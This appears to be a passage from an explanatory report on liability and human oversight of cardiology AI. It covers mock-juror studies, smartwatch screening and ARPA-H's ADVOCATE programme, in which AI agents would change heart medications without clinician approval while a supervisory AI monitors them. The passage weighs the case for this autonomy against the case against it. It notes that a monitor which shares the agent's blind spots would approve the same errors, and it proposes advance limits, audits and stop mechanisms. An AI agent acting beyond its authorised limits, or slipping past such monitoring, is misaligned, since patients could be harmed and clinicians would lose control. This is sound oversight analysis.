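Product liability law also lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A revised EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the directive lets a court presume one, provided the patient shows that it is likely. American law is less settled on whether software is a product. Many US states also allow the maker of a prescription product to meet its duty to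 warn patients by warning their doctor, who is then expected to pass the warning on.

A wrong result doesn't necessarily mean the software was defective, because it misses some weak hearts even when it works as advertised. The woman would also need to show, for example, that it performed worse than the manufacturer stated for patients like her. Otherwise the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer might all have behaved reasonably, and she would receive nothing. No-fault compensation schemes, such as Sweden's patient insurance, can help, but the Swedish scheme covers only avoidable injuries, and it is debatable whether an error that no specialist could have seen was avoidable.

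### What regulators and professional bodies expect

Medical regulators mostly keep responsibility with the doctor. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI and respond to its recommendations. The UK's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make using AI. These bodies have authority over doctors but not software companies, so their guidance focuses on what doctors should do.

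The AMA has taken a different position on software that works without a doctor. Since 2019 it has held that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. This seems right, since a doctor who takes no part in a decision can't make it safer.

Lawton and colleagues report that NHS England and UK regulators have so far endorsed AI that supports clinicians' decisions over AI that replaces them. The EU has no single body that licenses doctors, and negligence is mainly a matter for national law, but the AI Act's oversight duties also favour keeping a clinician involved. The US government is now funding an attempt to move cardiology AI beyond supporting clinicians' decisions.

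### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. After exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks, 1,356 participants remained.

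Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while lay juries usually decide the American malpractice cases that go to trial.

The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. A higher rating means the doctor seemed more reasonable.

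| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, first study | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, second study | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first study, going against the AI lowered the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while departing from standard care lowered it by only 0.68. People therefore judged a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against it. All the patients were harmed, so people judged doctors' mistakes less harshly when the doctors had followed the AI.

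The second study found the same pattern among US adults, but going against the AI lowered ratings by 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the first study. The drop may have been smaller because people have become less impressed by AI since 2020, or because the two studies recruited participants through different companies. German physicians were the most lenient overall. They rated the two doses almost equally when the AI had recommended them, which suggests that an AI recommendation can make an unusual treatment look normal to an expert.

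All but one of the average ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find the doctor's decision defensible in nearly every version. They were giving ratings rather than verdicts, and they heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors.

In other experiments, participants gave something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and half did when AI had also missed the bleed. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that 72.9% did when AI had found the bleed. In a second scenario, 65.2% sided with the patient when AI agreed with the radiologist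 and 78.7% when it didn't. Participants who learned the AI's error rates were less likely to side with the patient.

Those error rates would matter if a doctor were sued for dismissing the woman's original flag, a kind that is a false alarm about nine times in ten. Jurors who knew only that "the computer found heart disease and the doctor ignored it" might be harsh on the doctor. If they also knew how often such flags are wrong, they could judge whether the doctor's reasons were good enough.

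The same research team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 mock jurors who read about the same case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag; in the other, both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

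The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to have given credit for the extra effort. That is fair for a brain scan, because a second look may reveal the bleed. If a hospital applied the finding to low-ejection-fraction flags, doctors would have to read each ECG twice, although neither reading can show whether the flag is right. The second reading might protect the doctor in court, but it would not help the patient.

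### How liability can encourage either mistake

Fear of a lawsuit can push a clinician to accept a wrong AI output. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A clinician who disagrees and is right gets no comparable reward, since a patient who avoids an unnecessary test rarely finds out.

Fear of liability can also make a clinician reject a correct output. Before these experiments, legal scholars had warned that doctors would reject good but unusual advice because malpractice law favours standard care. The mock jurors were less hostile to such advice than the scholars expected. But doctors are influenced by what they believe about the law, and those who haven't heard of the experiments may still feel safest with the usual treatment. A hospital can even decide that it is safer not to install the software,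 because the software's flags could become evidence.

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how likely a court is to blame the doctor for it. After a flag like the woman's first one, an ultrasound is usually unnecessary but harmless, so a doctor is unlikely to be sued for ordering it. Dismissing the flag risks leaving a weak heart undiagnosed, with a warning on file that nobody followed up. Ordering the ultrasound is therefore both legally safe and good medicine. If the next test were an invasive angiogram, which can injure the patient, ordering it for fear of being sued could do real harm.

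### When the patient sees the result first

A smartwatch can give a patient a result before any clinician has approved it or knows about it. The watch shines light into the skin to measure the pulse, checks for irregular beats and notifies the wearer.

A Dutch trial called EQUAL tested this in 437 people aged 65 or over who had a raised risk of stroke and no history of atrial fibrillation. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) reports that half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day for six months, while the others received standard care. The trial found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group, according to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026). That is about 21 people compared with 5.

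In the EQUAL trial, a medical team remotely reviewed watch wearers' ECGs within 24 hours, so anyone who got a notification soon learned whether it was right. Someone who buys the same watch may get a notification on a Saturday night and have nobody to ask until Monday. EQUAL is therefore good evidence for a watch combined with a medical team, but weaker for a watch alone.

The benefit to patients of finding atrial fibrillation this way is also uncertain. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that earlier screening trials had mixed results and that larger trials are still testing whether treatment prevents strokes in these patients. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so clinicians should follow up a notification with a proper ECG and a conversation with the patient before prescribing any.

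Until a clinician receives the result, the manufacturer is responsible for making the notification accurate and clearly worded. The wearer decides whether to seek help, but it would be harsh to blame an 80-year-old for misunderstanding a badly written message. A clinic takes on responsibility once it invites patients to send in their recordings, because they will reasonably assume that someone is reading them. The clinic should tell patients if nobody reads the recordings at weekends.

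A cardiologist can check atrial fibrillation on a watch's ECG, but may not be able to check the next generation of alerts the same way. Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI helps smartwatch ECG sensors to detect structural heart disease* (2025) describes an algorithm that looks for structural disease in a watch's single-lead ECG. If manufacturers sent that result straight to wearers, millions of people could receive a warning that no doctor could confirm without an ultrasound.

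### ADVOCATE and agents that change treatment

A watch informs patients but doesn't treat them. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) wants to go further. Its ADVOCATE programme funds AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to look after people with heart failure or a previous heart attack between clinic visits.

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes an AI agent that a doctor would "prescribe" to a patient. The agent would talk to the patient directly and draw on their health record and wearable devices. It would answer questions, change appointments and suggest diagnoses. It would also order prescriptions and change existing ones, including drugs for high blood pressure, heart failure and atrial fibrillation, without waiting for approval.

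A second AI system, the supervisory agent, would monitor the first. It would assess the risk and uncertainty of each action, then allow the action or send it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisory agent could stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The supervisory agent would also log everything the first agent did. ARPA-H says it aims to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians have to approve the AI's outputs.

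In September 2026, ARPA-H announced the teams for the $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building competing patient-facing agents. Stanford University is building the supervisory agent, which will filter out unusual outputs, screen them against rules and use a slower AI auditor to investigate further. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will prepare to use the agents in their health systems. The American Heart Association has said it supports the programme, according to BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026), but it isn't independent of the programme, since the Duke team plans to use the association's national network.

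The two kinds of agent have different regulatory routes. The patient-facing agents count as medical devices, and their developers must send the FDA an application for authorization within 24 months of the award. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisory agent as a development tool, a category for methods that help evaluate medical devices. If the FDA agrees, hospitals and regulators could also use it to monitor agents for other diseases.

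Before the agents treat patients in large studies, they must do at least as well as cardiologists in tests, first with synthetic data and then with simulated patients. By the end of the second year, more than 95% of their actions must be appropriate, and fewer than 3% may involve a serious error. Randomized studies then compare the best systems with usual care by hospital admissions and deaths. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

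The 3 per cent limit would allow up to 360 serious errors a year if it applied to each decision and an agent made one dosing decision a month for each of 1,000 patients. The supervisory agent should catch some of these, and cardiologists make serious errors too. The limit is probably acceptable for deciding which prototypes to keep, but much too loose for unsupervised prescribing.

### Atman Health's division of labour

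Atman Health's design is meant to keep the language model away from dosing decisions. Hodson (2026), drawing on a company announcement, describes a language model that reads the records and talks to patients by phone or chat, and a separate engine that makes the clinical decisions. The engine follows fixed rules, so the same facts always lead to the same answer. The rules include more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. For each recommendation, the engine records the logic, the supporting evidence and the type of hazard.

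Suppose an ultrasound has confirmed that the woman has a weak heart, and she now takes a heart failure drug that lowers blood pressure and can raise potassium. The system phones her to ask how she feels. The language model turns her answers into facts, such as "dizziness: no". The engine combines these with her latest blood tests and blood pressure, checks for reasons not to change the drug, and either raises the dose, leaves it unchanged or refers her to a clinician.

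A cardiologist can check a decision to raise a patient's dose by reading the rule behind it and judging whether the rule is good, but can't check a neural network's score this way. A written rule also makes responsibility clearer. If the rule allowed a higher dose at a dangerous potassium level, a court could find the mistake in its text without having to understand a neural network.

The weak point is the step before the rules, when the language model records what the patient says. If the woman says she feels "a bit woozy in the mornings" and the model doesn't record this as dizziness, the engine will apply the right rule to the wrong facts. Deciding what a patient meant therefore has clinical consequences, even though Atman's chief executive says that everything with such consequences happens inside the engine. The system could reduce this risk by reading the facts back to her before it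 acts, and by keeping the recording so that a clinician can check the facts against it.

Atman plans to ask the FDA at month 12 for permission to test the system on patients, and to apply for authorization within 24 months through the De Novo route, which Viz HCM also used. This route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. ARPA-H describes the agents' functions as high-risk, so Atman will have to convince the FDA that safeguards can reduce the risk. Before applying, the company intends to run the system at one hospital in shadow mode, which means that its recommendations won't affect patients' care.

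### The case for acting without approval, and the case against

Supporters compare these agents with the care patients actually get, which often doesn't include regular care from a cardiologist. Heart failure treatment uses four classes of drugs, which clinicians have to introduce and increase over months, with blood tests along the way. Hodson reports that in major registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. He also cites an analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of 3,143 US counties. If a clinician had to approve every small dose change, the agent would still depend on people who are in short supply.

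The 46% of counties without a cardiologist tend to have small populations, so they contain far fewer than 46% of patients. Some people can't tolerate the target doses, can't afford the drugs or don't want more tablets, and an agent can't solve all of that. Even so, the 1% figure is so low that a lack of follow-up is very likely part of the reason.

The main argument against this is that mistakes can do serious harm quickly. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, says that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with kidney injury or a dangerous heart rhythm. A wrong rule in an agent affects everyone who uses it, so the harm isn't limited to one doctor's patients, as it is when a doctor has a wrong idea about a drug.

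A supervisory agent reduces this risk only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it monitors. Two language models trained on similar texts could make the same mistake about a patient, and the supervisory agent would then approve it. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, considers the supervisory agent the harder part of the project, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

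Sending difficult cases to a human is also a problem because the places that most need an agent have the fewest clinicians to take over from it. If 5% of the 12,000 yearly decisions in the earlier example needed a clinician, clinicians would have to handle about 12 decisions a week, many of them urgent, for every 1,000 patients.

The argument for autonomy is therefore strongest for small, reversible steps with good monitoring, such as raising a dose slightly when recent blood tests are normal. It is much weaker for starting blood thinners or dealing with new chest pain.

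### Human control without case-by-case approval

If nobody approves each decision, people have to exercise control before and after it, starting with limits set in advance. A hospital might let the agent raise a dose by one step if the patient's potassium, kidney function and blood pressure are within set ranges, and exclude patients with severe kidney disease. ARPA-H expects the health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. The doctors who set these limits should answer for them, and they have time to think carefully, unlike a doctor with an inbox full of alerts.

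Escalation needs a named person, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if that person doesn't respond. A valve referral can go ahead unless a doctor stops it, because a mistaken referral does little harm. If the clinician doesn't respond, a proposed dose increase should not go ahead, and a dangerous potassium level should trigger a call to another clinician or an emergency service.

Audits have to include decisions that the supervisory agent classified as safe, because the unsafe decisions it missed will be among them. They also have to be large enough to catch uncommon errors. If one in 100 dose changes contained a serious error, a cardiologist who reviewed 100 random changes would have about a 37% chance of seeing no serious errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 changes, that chance would fall to about 5%.

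Someone needs the power to stop the agent, either for one patient or for everyone. Patients should be able to stop it for themselves by asking for a human. The drugs must continue when the agent stops, because people with heart failure can get worse without them. A safe stop would leave each dose as it is and give a clinic the list of patients who need a call. The hospital has to keep enough staff to make those calls, or it will be reluctant to stop the agent when something goes wrong.

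The doctor who prescribed the agent could still end up in Elish's crumple zone. One prescription might lead to dozens of decisions that the doctor never sees, and a patient who is harmed may remember only the doctor's name. The doctor should answer for choosing a suitable patient, explaining what the agent does and responding to its requests for help. The company should answer for the agent's rules and how it interprets what patients say, and the hospital for the limits on its use, the audits and the staff. They should put this division in writing before the first patient uses the agent, because after an accident each will have a reason to describe the division differently.
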